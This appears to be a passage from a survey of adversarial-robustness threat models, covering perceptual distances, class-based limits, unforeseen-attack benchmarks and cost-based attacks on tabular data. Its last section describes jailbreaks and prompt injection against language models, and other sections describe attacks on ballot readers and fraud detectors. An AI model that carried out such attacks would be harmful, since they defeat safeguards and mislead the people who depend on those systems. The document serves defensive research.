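All these attacks find nearly invisible changes that the distance measures as large. In a threat model, this produces false negatives. The effect on defenders seems moderate so far, because perceptually trained networks still withstood 45% to 47% of the L∞ attacks on ImageNet-100. An attacker bound by LPIPS would look for the opposite fault, a visible change at a small distance. Perceptual PGD favours steps in directions that barely affect φ, yet people noticed its changes less often than those of the Lagrangian attack. There is much less evidence about this second fault, which would cause false positives by letting visible changes into the allowed set.

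### Robust and certified perceptual distances

Adversarial training can make the distance itself more stable. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes a version of LPIPS trained in this way, which gives small values for small perturbations where the ordinary version gives large ones. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained CLIP so that its output for a perturbed picture stays close to the original network's output for the clean one. With perturbations of up to 4/255, one such network matched human judgments on 71.8% of attacked NIGHTS comparisons, up from 0.0% before retraining. Its match rate on unaltered pictures also rose, from 85.1% to 91.1%, which is encouraging because making a network more robust usually lowers its accuracy.

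The gain helps filters that recognise unsafe images by their similarity to known ones. Croce and colleagues tested such filters against an attacker who added noise of up to 8/255 to make unsafe images pass as safe. A filter based on the retrained CLIP was still 75% accurate, while those based on other distances were below 40%.

Proofs are harder to obtain. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a network to imitate DreamSim under the constraint that its output f never moves further than its input does in L2. It also scales f to length 1, which gives

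|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

Networks with such a limit are called Lipschitz networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that feed-forward networks built from standard layers have a finite limit of this kind, but attention layers are an exception. DreamSim's three networks contain attention layers, which is why an imitation is needed. Earlier certificates for perceptual distances relied on randomized smoothing and on the triangle inequality, which these distances generally don't satisfy, so the bounds were very loose.

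The imitation agreed with people on 82.9% of unaltered comparisons, 13 points fewer than DreamSim. It provably kept the right answer for 66.4% at an L2 radius of 0.14, 44.9% at 0.28 and 23.5% at 0.42. These radii are tiny pixel distances. The certificate limits how much the perceptual distance can change when the pixels change slightly. It doesn't prove that two pictures at a small perceptual distance look alike, which an allowed set requires.

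The distance also depends on the human judgments used to train it. BAPPS contains patches of 64 by 64 pixels with distortions such as blur, while NIGHTS contains larger synthetic pictures that differ in pose, perspective, colour or the number of objects. The retrained CLIP network kept 71.8% agreement on attacked NIGHTS pictures but only 20.3% on BAPPS. In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026), DreamSim rated two crops of one texture as closer than a crop and a generated imitation more consistently than two other distances did. That is useful for judging textures, but a threat model for unnoticed changes should treat two crops of a brick wall as far apart, because they are visibly different pictures.

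DreamSim and the original, weighted version of LPIPS are fitted to human judgments of which of two images looks more like a third. These judgments don't show whether people would notice the difference between two images, so a distance can rank almost every pair correctly without giving a reliable value for ε. Setting ε requires tests in which people say whether two images are the same or different. Both the LPIPS developers and Laidlaw and colleagues ran such tests.

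## Allowed sets built from class information or image transformations

Perceptual distances depend on human judgements of similarity, which even experts would struggle to provide for some kinds of data. Some researchers instead use a dataset's labels, which indicate where the other classes lie, to decide which changes an attacker may make. Others list the permitted transformations.

### Projected displacement

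*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, by Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, introduces projected displacement, which measures how far a perturbation moves an image towards another class.

A direction u, written as a vector of L2 length 1, is unsafe for an image x if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. Let g(x, u) be the distance at which the label first changes. The threat of a perturbation δ is

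d(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) ÷ g(x, u)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image along u. A threat of 1 means that δ has covered the full distance to the class boundary along some unsafe direction. If δ changes the correct label, its own direction is unsafe and its length exceeds g, so its threat is above 1. A limit of 1 therefore rules out every label-changing false positive.

Nobody knows the correct label of every possible image, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the threat from training images. For an ImageNet image x, they pick 50 varied images from each of the other 999 classes. They treat the direction from x to each picked image x̃ as unsafe. The label must change somewhere before x̃, and they assume it changes halfway, so g = ½‖x̃ − x‖₂.

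Suppose an image has only two values and lies at (0, 0), and the sample contains two images of other classes, A at (4, 0) and B at (0, 10). The assumed boundaries are then 2 away toward A and 5 away toward B.

| Perturbation | L2 length | Towards A | Towards B | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3/2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3/5 | 0.6 |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These perturbations have the same size under every Lp norm, but a threat limit of 1 forbids only the first. The allowed set contains all points whose first coordinate is at most 2 and whose second is at most 5. Each sampled image adds one condition of this kind, which allows everything on one side of a flat boundary. Because the boundaries are flat, any point on the line segment between two allowed perturbations also meets every condition, so the set is convex.

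Convexity makes attacks easier to compute. An attacker can project a perturbation back into the set exactly, or shrink it until its threat equals the limit, since threat grows in proportion to size. Sets based on LPIPS or DreamSim allow only approximate projections.

### Blur, noise and snow on ImageNet

To test the measure, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of common corruption at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and treated all the corruptions as harmless. For label-changing perturbations, they used the differences between pairs of photographs from different classes. They set each limit at about half the average value for these pairs. The table gives the values for one photograph of a lionfish, with the corruptions at the highest strength.

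| Change | L∞ | DreamSim | Projected displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Change to another class | 0.90 | 0.64 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Brightening | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 0.49 | 1.87 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

Projected displacement allows the noise, blur and compression, all of which the L∞ limit wrongly excludes. DreamSim allows the blur and compression but not the noise. Across all the photographs, both measures could exclude the class changes while still including most corruptions, which L∞ could not do.

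Projected displacement also has false negatives, such as the brightened lionfish. Brightening probably counts as a threat because it moves the picture towards the brighter photographs in the sample. Muthukumar and colleagues defend the high values for strong fog and snow by arguing that such weather hides most of the content.

The measure needs labels but no judgements of similarity. It also needs a lot of memory, since the sampled ImageNet images contain about 7.5 billion values. It addresses only the label standard, because it isn't designed to predict what people notice.

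### Dependence on the sampled images

Label changes are easy to detect in the ImageNet test because Muthukumar and colleagues both built and tested the measure using differences between photographs. A change that alters the label but leaves most of the picture unchanged is harder to detect. For the striped picture with the bird, the result depends entirely on which pictures without birds are in the sample.

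| Sampled birdless pictures | Threat of erasing the bird | Threat of the one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| The same stripes | 2 | 0 |
| Stripes with black and white swapped | 0 | 1.99 |
| Both | 2 | 1.99 |

With the first sample, a limit of 1 allows the shift and forbids the erasure, which no Lp norm can do. With the second, the same limit wrongly allows the erasure and wrongly forbids the shift, which swaps black and white almost everywhere and so moves the picture nearly all the way to the sampled one. Including both pictures in the sample removes the false positive but not the false negative.

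A perturbation can also change the true label without pointing towards any sampled photograph. Its threat cannot exceed its L2 size divided by half the distance to the nearest sampled image. Gaziv and colleagues changed what people saw with perturbations of size 30. ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart, and at that distance these perturbations have a threat of at most 30/65, or 0.46. A limit of 1 would allow all of them unless the sample included an image of another class less than 60 away. The problem arises because the threat is measured along straight lines between photographs. The midpoint of such a line is a double exposure, but a well-aimed change can alter what people see at a much smaller L2 size.

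Even when every correct label is known, the exact definition of threat produces false negatives, meaning it forbids some perturbations that keep the correct label. Suppose the only class boundary is a vertical line 2 units to the right of x. The perturbation (0, 5) runs parallel to this boundary, so it doesn't change the class. But the diagonal direction up and to the right is unsafe. The boundary is 2.83 units away along that diagonal, and (0, 5) has a component of 3.54 along it. The threat of (0, 5) is the ratio of these lengths, 1.25, so a limit of 1 forbids it.

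Muthukumar and colleagues also rescored six ImageNet models from RobustBench, limiting both L∞ size and threat, as measured by projected displacement, to 16/255. Adding the threat limit raised the best model's accuracy from 25% to 32%. XCiT-L12 rose from 4% to 17% and moved from last place to fifth. They take the higher scores as a sign that the threat limit removes label-changing perturbations. This is doubtful, because any extra limit on the attacker should raise scores. The threat limit used here is also only 0.06, while the intended limit is 1, so most of the perturbations it removes count as safe under the measure. A limit of 1 would exclude hardly anything from this L∞ ball, where no perturbation has an L2 size above 24.3. The attack was also not designed for the new set, and they note that adapted attacks often give lower scores.

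### Radii that differ between images and classes

A simpler use of class information is to keep the norm ball but give each image its own radius, as Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman do in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*. They update each radius after every pass through the training data:

- Attack the image at a radius slightly larger than the last one. If the model keeps the original label, adopt the larger radius.
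- Otherwise, attack at the old radius, and keep it if the model withstands the attack.
- If the model fails there too, reduce the radius.

Training usually starts with about ten passes at a fixed radius, because an untrained network makes so many mistakes that all the radii would shrink. The table compares the method's accuracy, in per cent, with that of adversarial training at a fixed radius of 16/255, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

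| Training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 51.0 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 35.8 |
| Adaptive radius | 62.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 39.9 | 22.7 |

On CIFAR-10, a smaller network gained 4 points of accuracy on unaltered images and lost about 1 point under attack at 8/255. Part of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore comes from using the same radius for every image.

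Smaller radii around ambiguous pictures reduce false positives in which the correct label changes, and larger radii elsewhere reduce false negatives. Setting the radii properly requires knowing how far each image can move before its correct label changes. The rule relies on the model's failures instead, so a clear picture that the model finds difficult also gets a small radius. The same applies to max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which pushes the model's decision boundary away from each correctly classified example, up to a preset distance, as *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) explains.

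Limits can also depend on the pair of classes. In one variant of projected displacement, Muthukumar and colleagues multiply g by a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for similar classes. The attacker may then move an image of a foxhound less far towards a wolfhound than towards a fire engine, so a model is penalized less for confusing two breeds of dog. They derive the similarity between classes from pixel distances, DreamSim and the WordNet hierarchy. This variant changed the scores of the six models by at most one percentage point.

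### Giving large perturbations a mixed label

All these methods still train the model to give the original label throughout the allowed set. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, relaxed that rule to raise the CIFAR-10 threshold to 16/255. At that size, some perturbed images look unchanged while others begin to resemble another class, and ordinary adversarial training performs poorly on this mixture. When the threshold rose from 8/255 to 16/255, PGD training's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. With TRADES, even accuracy against attacks at 16/255 fell, from 19.3% to 10.1%.

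Ideally, a model would have to match human labels on the attacked images, except where people can't decide. Since collecting those labels during training is impractical, Addepalli and colleagues use the network's own predictions instead. They reason that large perturbations made to fool a robust network tend to look like the class the network predicts.

Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, gradually raises the threshold and trains in the usual way up to 12/255. After that it alternates between two kinds of training step. The first kind attacks the image at a reference threshold of at least 16/255, which gives a perturbation δ̂, and then clips it to the current threshold. The training target for the clipped image is a mixture of two predictions:

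α f(x) + (1 − α) f(x + δ̂)

Suppose the network gives a clean photograph a 90% probability of "frog" and 5% of "deer", but gives the strongly attacked version 30% for "frog" and 60% for "deer". With α = 0.8, the target is 78% "frog" and 16% "deer".

The other kind of step looks for perturbations that preserve the label. The attack maximises the loss minus a penalty on the LPIPS distance, and the target is the prediction for the clean image. LPIPS with an ordinary AlexNet couldn't separate the two kinds of perturbation, so the method computes the distance with an averaged copy of the network being trained.

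The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong gradient attack. AWP, the best earlier method in the comparison, also perturbs the network's weights during training.

| Training | Unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 80.5 | 50.1 | 19.7 |
| Full method | 80.2 | 51.4 | 22.7 |
| Without mixed labels | 79.3 | 50.6 | 23.7 |
| Without mixed labels or LPIPS | 77.2 | 50.5 | 24.9 |

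Most of the improvement over AWP at 16/255 must come from other changes to the training, since the version without mixed labels or LPIPS scores highest there. Together, these two components raise accuracy on unaltered images by 3 points and lower it at 16/255 by 2. A lower score at 16/255 is desirable if the attack has changed what some of those images show, but it could also mean the model is less robust. Determining which is true would require human labels for the attacked images, which Addepalli and colleagues did not collect.

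The method is meant to make a larger allowed set usable, reducing false negatives while training the model on fewer wrong labels. Its weakness is that it uses a network in place of human judgement, so if the network is wrong about an attacked image, the mixed target contains part of the mistake. Training normally up to 12/255 also relies on labels not changing below that size, but Bartoldson and colleagues judged 7.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images invalid after attacks at 8/255.

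Addepalli and colleagues also found that low-contrast images change class under smaller perturbations than high-contrast ones. Contrast is easy to measure without labels or a trained model, so it could help set a separate radius for each image.

### Unions of norms and named transformations

A defender concerned about rotations can add them to the allowed set. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied unions of allowed sets, where the attacker may choose either L∞ noise or a rotation and shift for each image. They trained models on whichever perturbation produced the larger loss, and also on all of them at once.

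Tramèr and Boneh's theoretical example shows how robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. The class y is −1 or 1. One strong feature equals y most of the time, and many weak features each average only ηy, with noise of standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, their sum averages 200 for the positive class and usually reveals the class. An L∞ attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.04 can lower the sum by 400, which makes the weak features look like the other class but barely affects the strong one. An L1 attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can reverse the strong feature but can lower the sum by only 2. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an average error of at least 50% against these two attacks, so none does better than guessing.

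The conflict was milder on real images. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images, with L∞ thresholds of 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The third column shows the best possible accuracy if robustness to one kind of change did not reduce robustness to the other.

| Allowed changes | Best model trained on one kind | Possible without a trade-off | Trained on the worse of the two | Same model, mixed attack |
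|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: L∞, or rotation and shift | 0.2 | 91.4 | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10: L∞, or rotation and shift | 8.7 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10: L∞ or L1 | 53.1 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Training on both kinds of change made models much more robust to rotations and shifts, though they scored 5 to 8 points below the ideal. Training computation grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change.

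A model trained on MNIST against L∞, L1 and L2 perturbations together seemed robust under gradient attacks, but its accuracy was only about 50% once the tests included attacks that don't use gradients. Its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. Small changes to dark pixels therefore had no effect on the loss, so L1 and L2 attackers couldn't use the gradient to decide how to change those pixels, although a larger change to them could still fool the model.

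The last column of the table shows the effect of mixed attacks, which the union does not cover. A mixed attack might use half the permitted rotation and shift together with half the permitted noise. On MNIST, this reduced accuracy by another 21 points. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for linear classifiers, mixing two Lp attacks this way gives the attacker no advantage, but mixing noise with rotations can. The networks behaved similarly. A defender can add mixtures to the set, but then has to decide which combinations to allow.

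A union of allowed sets removes only the false negatives covered by the transformations the defender thought to include. It keeps all the false positives of the sets it combines, since adding rotations to an L∞ ball doesn't remove any label-changing perturbations the ball already contains. The defender has to know which transformations attackers will use and how far each can go before the label changes.

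### Attacks that the defender did not list

A defender can't list every attack in advance, so some benchmarks test models on attacks not used in training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adversarially trained 48 models and tested them against eight attacks. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, averages robustness over six of these: L1 noise, warps, changes to JPEG encoding, fog, snow and a patterned texture called Gabor noise. Each attack is optimised to fool the model. In the snow attack, for example, the attacker chooses the brightness of every snowflake. A score of 100 on an attack means the model does as well as models trained against that attack.

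| Training (ε on the 0–255 scale) | Unaltered accuracy | Score against L∞ | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, ε = 8, and L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Moderate L∞ training tripled the average score, which supports the view that robustness inside a ball carries over to other changes. But from ε = 4 to ε = 16, the L∞ score kept rising while the average fell, so testing only L∞ attacks would have led to choosing a model with a lower average. Adding L∞ to L2 training doubled the computation and raised the average by only 0.1, so training on a larger union of balls does not necessarily prepare a model for changes outside it.

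In a 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues added 18 attacks to the benchmark. They ran a human study to check that the attacks, at the standard strength, preserve what the images show. The main score is a model's average accuracy over eight attacks. The table gives this score and the model's accuracy against the most damaging of the eight, both in per cent.

| Model | L∞ at 4/255 | Average of eight | Most damaging of eight |
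|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training at 8/255 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training at 5 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ViT-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, had the highest average without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large beat both adversarially trained ResNets on average, although L∞ noise fooled it every time. These models differ in size, design and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Among the ResNet-50 models, norm-bounded training clearly helped.

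Some other methods improved on norm-bounded training. On CIFAR-10, combining L∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, which mixes training images with other pictures, raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual adversarial training reached 26.2%, versus 22.6% for the best norm-trained network. Kaufmann and colleagues also report that a method trained on several norms reached 51.1% on CIFAR-10, versus 21.4% for the best single norm. But elsewhere in their paper, single-norm training scores 41.5% to 45.8% on the same benchmark, so the real gain may be much smaller.

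Average accuracy across attacks can overstate security, because an attacker can pick whichever attack works best. ConvNeXt-V2-large averages 19.2%, but the JPEG attack alone reduces its accuracy to zero. Even DINOv2 can be right at most 14.2% of the time against an attacker who can use all eight attacks. Whether such an attacker exists, and would use attacks like artificial snow, depends on what the model is for.

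## Threat models built from the attacker's goals, constraints and costs

In threat models based on perceptual distances, class-based limits or lists of transformations, the attacker starts from a given input and the altered version must stay related to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most real attackers have no reason to accept this restriction. They found it in well over fifty papers on defences, where the attacker receives a random input from the dataset and can make any change within an Lp threshold. They count any input designed to make a model err as an adversarial example, whether or not it resembles an input the model gets right.

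### What different attackers can submit

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | No convincing case by 2018 (the printed ballots below come close) |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match to get past a copyright filter |
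| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to people | A banned person wears a disguise that has to pass both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spammer designs an image from scratch to deliver an advertisement |
| No constraint | Anything | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

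The pirate's viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. The spammer and the thief have no original input, so there is nothing to measure a perturbation's norm from. Gilmer and colleagues accept that many attackers benefit from being hard to notice, for instance because the attack then works for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with an imperceptible change can still make a larger one or start from a different input.

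### Whether the usual examples fit the rules

Gilmer and colleagues take the applications mentioned in papers on defences and ask whether the norm bound describes each situation and whether an attacker would bother with a small perturbation. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can more easily knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which works against every model. A number plate that only software misreads will at best send the photograph to a human reviewer, whereas a spray that overexposes the photograph stops the reviewer from reading the plate too. A cheque that a cash machine reads as a larger sum won't pass a bank clerk's inspection, so ordinary forgery may work better.

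These are judgements about what is plausible, and Gilmer and colleagues describe their own scenarios as sketches. The stop-sign comparison also favours their argument, since someone will probably report a fallen sign, while a subtly altered one might stay up for months.

They also propose a simple check, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier. Based on error rates on unaltered photographs, an attacker would need about 8 tries on average against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and about 21 against its ordinarily trained counterpart. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with his colleagues about how much this matters. He thinks the number of errors matters less than how easily attackers can find and repeat them, and that defenders should weight accuracy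 on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack by how often they expect an attack. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ changes of 0.3. They left each digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched and changed the rest of the picture freely, which reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the model. The digits stayed readable, but the background changes were so large under every norm that a norm ball big enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

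Adversarial patches are just as easy to see. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 attack by Brown and colleagues that stamps a conspicuous patch on a picture to make the classifier always predict the same class. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph. If it changes each colour value by half the brightness range, its L2 size is about 43, while the usual 8/255 limit allows at most 12.2. The patch works wherever nobody is checking, but perceptual threat models exclude it too.

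### Printed ballots

US voters usually mark paper ballots by filling in a bubble next to a name, and a machine-learning model could read them. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* considers an attacker who controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to one candidate's blank bubbles. This attacker has a reason to hide the noise, because voters see the ballot before marking it and know what a blank bubble looks like.

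The attacker's goal also determines how many ballots they must alter. Suppose candidate B has 50% of the votes, candidate A has 48%, and 2% of voters leave the race blank. If the model reads A's bubble as filled on every altered ballot, blank ballots become votes for A. Ballots for B appear to have two marks, and the researchers assume officials discard them. Each altered ballot then reduces B's lead by 0.52 votes on average, so altering about 3.8% of ballots (0.02/0.52) erases the lead. Officials would also discard 1.9% of all ballots, which might well prompt a hand count.

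The six election security experts who accepted an L∞ limit of 16/255 also set limits of 20 for L1, 2 for L2 and one pixel for L0. These limits are inconsistent, since an L1 limit of 20 lets the attacker turn 20 pixels from white to black. The experts judged examples from particular attacks at six preset strengths, and the next L0 option after one pixel was ten. Their limits therefore reflect how those attacks look at those strengths, not every perturbation the limits allow.

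The researchers then printed and scanned 144,000 attacked bubbles across all strengths. The table shows the models' accuracy, in per cent, at the experts' limits.

| Model | L∞, digital | L∞, printed | L1, digital | L1, printed | L2, digital | L2, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (linear) | 50.0 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 50.0 | 55.2 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 70.8 | 0.0 | 94.6 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 97.1 | 0.0 | 98.9 |
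| CaiT | 50.0 | 54.0 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 49.8 | 50.3 |

This attacker can succeed completely even when accuracy is 50%, because models often read every blank bubble as filled while reading the filled ones correctly. Printing made the L∞ attack on VGG-16 and ResNet-20 harmless but barely weakened any of the three attacks on CaiT. A digital test would have ranked ResNet-20 as the least robust model, but it was the most robust once the images were printed. The test therefore had to include the printer and scanner, as well as a threshold chosen to suit the setting.

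### Equal distances at different prices

Pixels all measure the same thing, but the columns of a table don't. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraud detector that sees a payment's amount and the device that sent it. It makes little sense to ask whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. They replace the distance with a cost:

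c(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here c is the attacker's cost of changing record x into x′, and ε is the attacker's budget. Increasing a value may cost more than decreasing it, and the total cost is the sum of the costs for each column.

Suppose a loan application has four yes/no entries, coded as 1 and 0. Kireev and colleagues assume the costs below for changing such entries, based partly on prices from darknet markets.

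| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an e-mail address | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $0.10 |
| Add a work phone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Put someone else's car in the applicant's name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $100 |
| Claim a degree with a forged diploma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $1,000 |
| E-mail, phone and car together | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 | $110.10 |

An applicant with a budget of $150 can afford the first three changes together but not the diploma. No threshold under any of these norms allows the three changes and forbids the diploma, just as none could allow the shifted striped picture and forbid the one without the bird.

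Even within one column, equal changes can cost different amounts. Kireev and colleagues assume that an applicant can improve a credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by paying to share the credit of someone with a perfect score. Each payment halves the gap to 1, so going from x to x′ takes log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)) payments. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 takes one payment, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 takes about 0.15 of a payment.

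Kireev and colleagues also model a second type of attacker, who weighs the cost against the gain, g(x). This attacker proceeds only if the utility, defined as gain minus cost, is at least τ, so the most they will spend on a record is g(x) − τ. With τ = 0, the forged diploma is worth buying for a loan of $200,000 but not for one of $500.

Kireev and colleagues tested their attacks on about 600,000 card payments. They priced a new device type at $0.10, a new e-mail domain at $0.20 and a new type of payment card at $20. On average across three kinds of model, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10, too little for a new card, and 57% of the time with $30. Against TabNet, a neural network for tables, nearly every record could yield a successful attack, with an average profit of $125.

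A defender who knows which columns an attacker can change can ignore them. This reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 77.3% in detecting Twitter bots, from 75.5% to 68.5% for card payments and from 68.0% to 55.6% for home loans. For the bots, this is a nearly complete defence with almost no loss of accuracy, provided the list of columns is right. The defence is impossible under a norm bound on images, because the attacker can change every pixel.

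Adversarial training against a fixed budget also worked when the defender had estimated the attacker's budget correctly. But on the home loan data, it did little to stop profit-seeking attackers, and one model trained this way raised their profit. Training against profit-seeking attackers helped against both them and budget-limited attackers. Kireev and colleagues recommend this training when the defender doesn't know the attacker's objective.

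Their threat model doesn't require the correct label to stay the same. This makes sense for a forged diploma, but it leaves unclear whether an applicant who really improves their finances counts as an attacker.

Ballet and colleagues keep the idea of imperceptibility and adapt it to loan applications that an expert might check. They weight each change by the column's importance, so changing income counts for more than changing the number of pets. Measured in L2 norm, their attack's changes were 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, an attack designed for images, but they were smaller once weighted. The attack fooled the model about 95% of the time on three of four datasets and 86% on the other. The weights came from each column's correlation with the outcome, and no loan officers took part, so it is unknown whether experts would overlook the changes.

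### Records that must be possible and programs that must run

Some of an attacker's changes produce records that cannot exist. For example, TCP and UDP are two protocols for sending data over a network, and only TCP traffic has TCP flags, so a monitoring system can discard a UDP record that has them. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned rules of this kind from network-intrusion and phishing data. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke these rules, and enforcing the rules raised a model's accuracy by up to 34%. They concluded that such data are naturally more robust than images.

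*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) disputes this conclusion. Its attack scales each step to the column it changes, alters few columns, and then uses a logic solver to make the record obey the rules. On the phishing data, 87.6% of the records it produced obeyed the rules and fooled the model, compared with 60% for the attacks of Sheatsley and colleagues. Ordinary PGD, which had no access to the rules, reached 3.3%. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from using attacks that were poorly suited to the data.

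Like a norm bound, learned rules can allow invalid inputs and exclude valid ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested for both errors on bank records, using four rules that two of them had written by hand for an earlier paper. Sheatsley and colleagues' learned rules accepted 99.1% of genuine records but rejected only 7.9% of those altered to break a handwritten rule. Another learned set, which Ben-Tov and colleagues preferred, rejected 75.1% of the altered records but also 11.7% of genuine ones. The handwritten rules are imperfect too. One requires students to be single and at most 35, which is usually true, but a genuine record could break it.

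In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a network-intrusion detector on 1,000 records with four features. HopSkipJump, an attack from image research, changed the model's answer on 81.8% of them, but it had set entries that can only be 0 or 1 to values as high as 247,739. When Silva and colleagues discounted implausible records, the rate fell to 0.12%. A version of HopSkipJump that converted its results to valid entries changed 42.9% of answers, and A2PM, a method that respects the structure of tables, changed 89.2%. On their robustness scale from 0 to 100, the model's worst-case score was 73 with the original attacks and 13 with those suited to tables.

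The discount is mostly another distance threshold. Records within a distance of about 4 count in full, and the penalty for invalid entries applies only beyond that, so a small but impossible change would still count as a success. The conversion step doesn't check whether a protocol and a connection state can occur together, so some of the 42.9% may be impossible too.

Altered malware must still run and do its damage. Changing one byte can break it, but encrypting most of the file changes nearly every byte and leaves it working once it decrypts itself. Gilmer and colleagues note that sophisticated malware authors already use encryption this way. They find it implausible that such authors would start from a random sample and change only a few of the features a detector measures. Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment, which allowed only additions, came closer to a real constraint.

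Ben-Tov and colleagues know of no general method for producing working files or web pages across domains, so researchers keep designing new attacks for each domain. In a case study on real phishing pages, Ben-Tov and colleagues edited the pages by hand, using altered records as a guide. Records that obeyed their preferred rules were easier to turn into real pages than records from earlier methods.

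### Language models

Text has no agreed measure of distance. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Even an agreed measure would be of little use for attacks on chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that an image attack needs a limit because replacing a cat with a dog changes the right answer instead of fooling the model. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers forbid, has no original to stay close to, because the model should never produce that content, whatever the prompt.

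Many of these attacks, such as role-play, very long prompts or strings of gibberish, are easy to see. Some attackers also retrain the model or remove parts of it. Prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads, has no natural bound either. Rando and colleagues add that success is harder to measure than it is for images, because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often leave this decision to another language model, which may make mistakes or be attacked itself.

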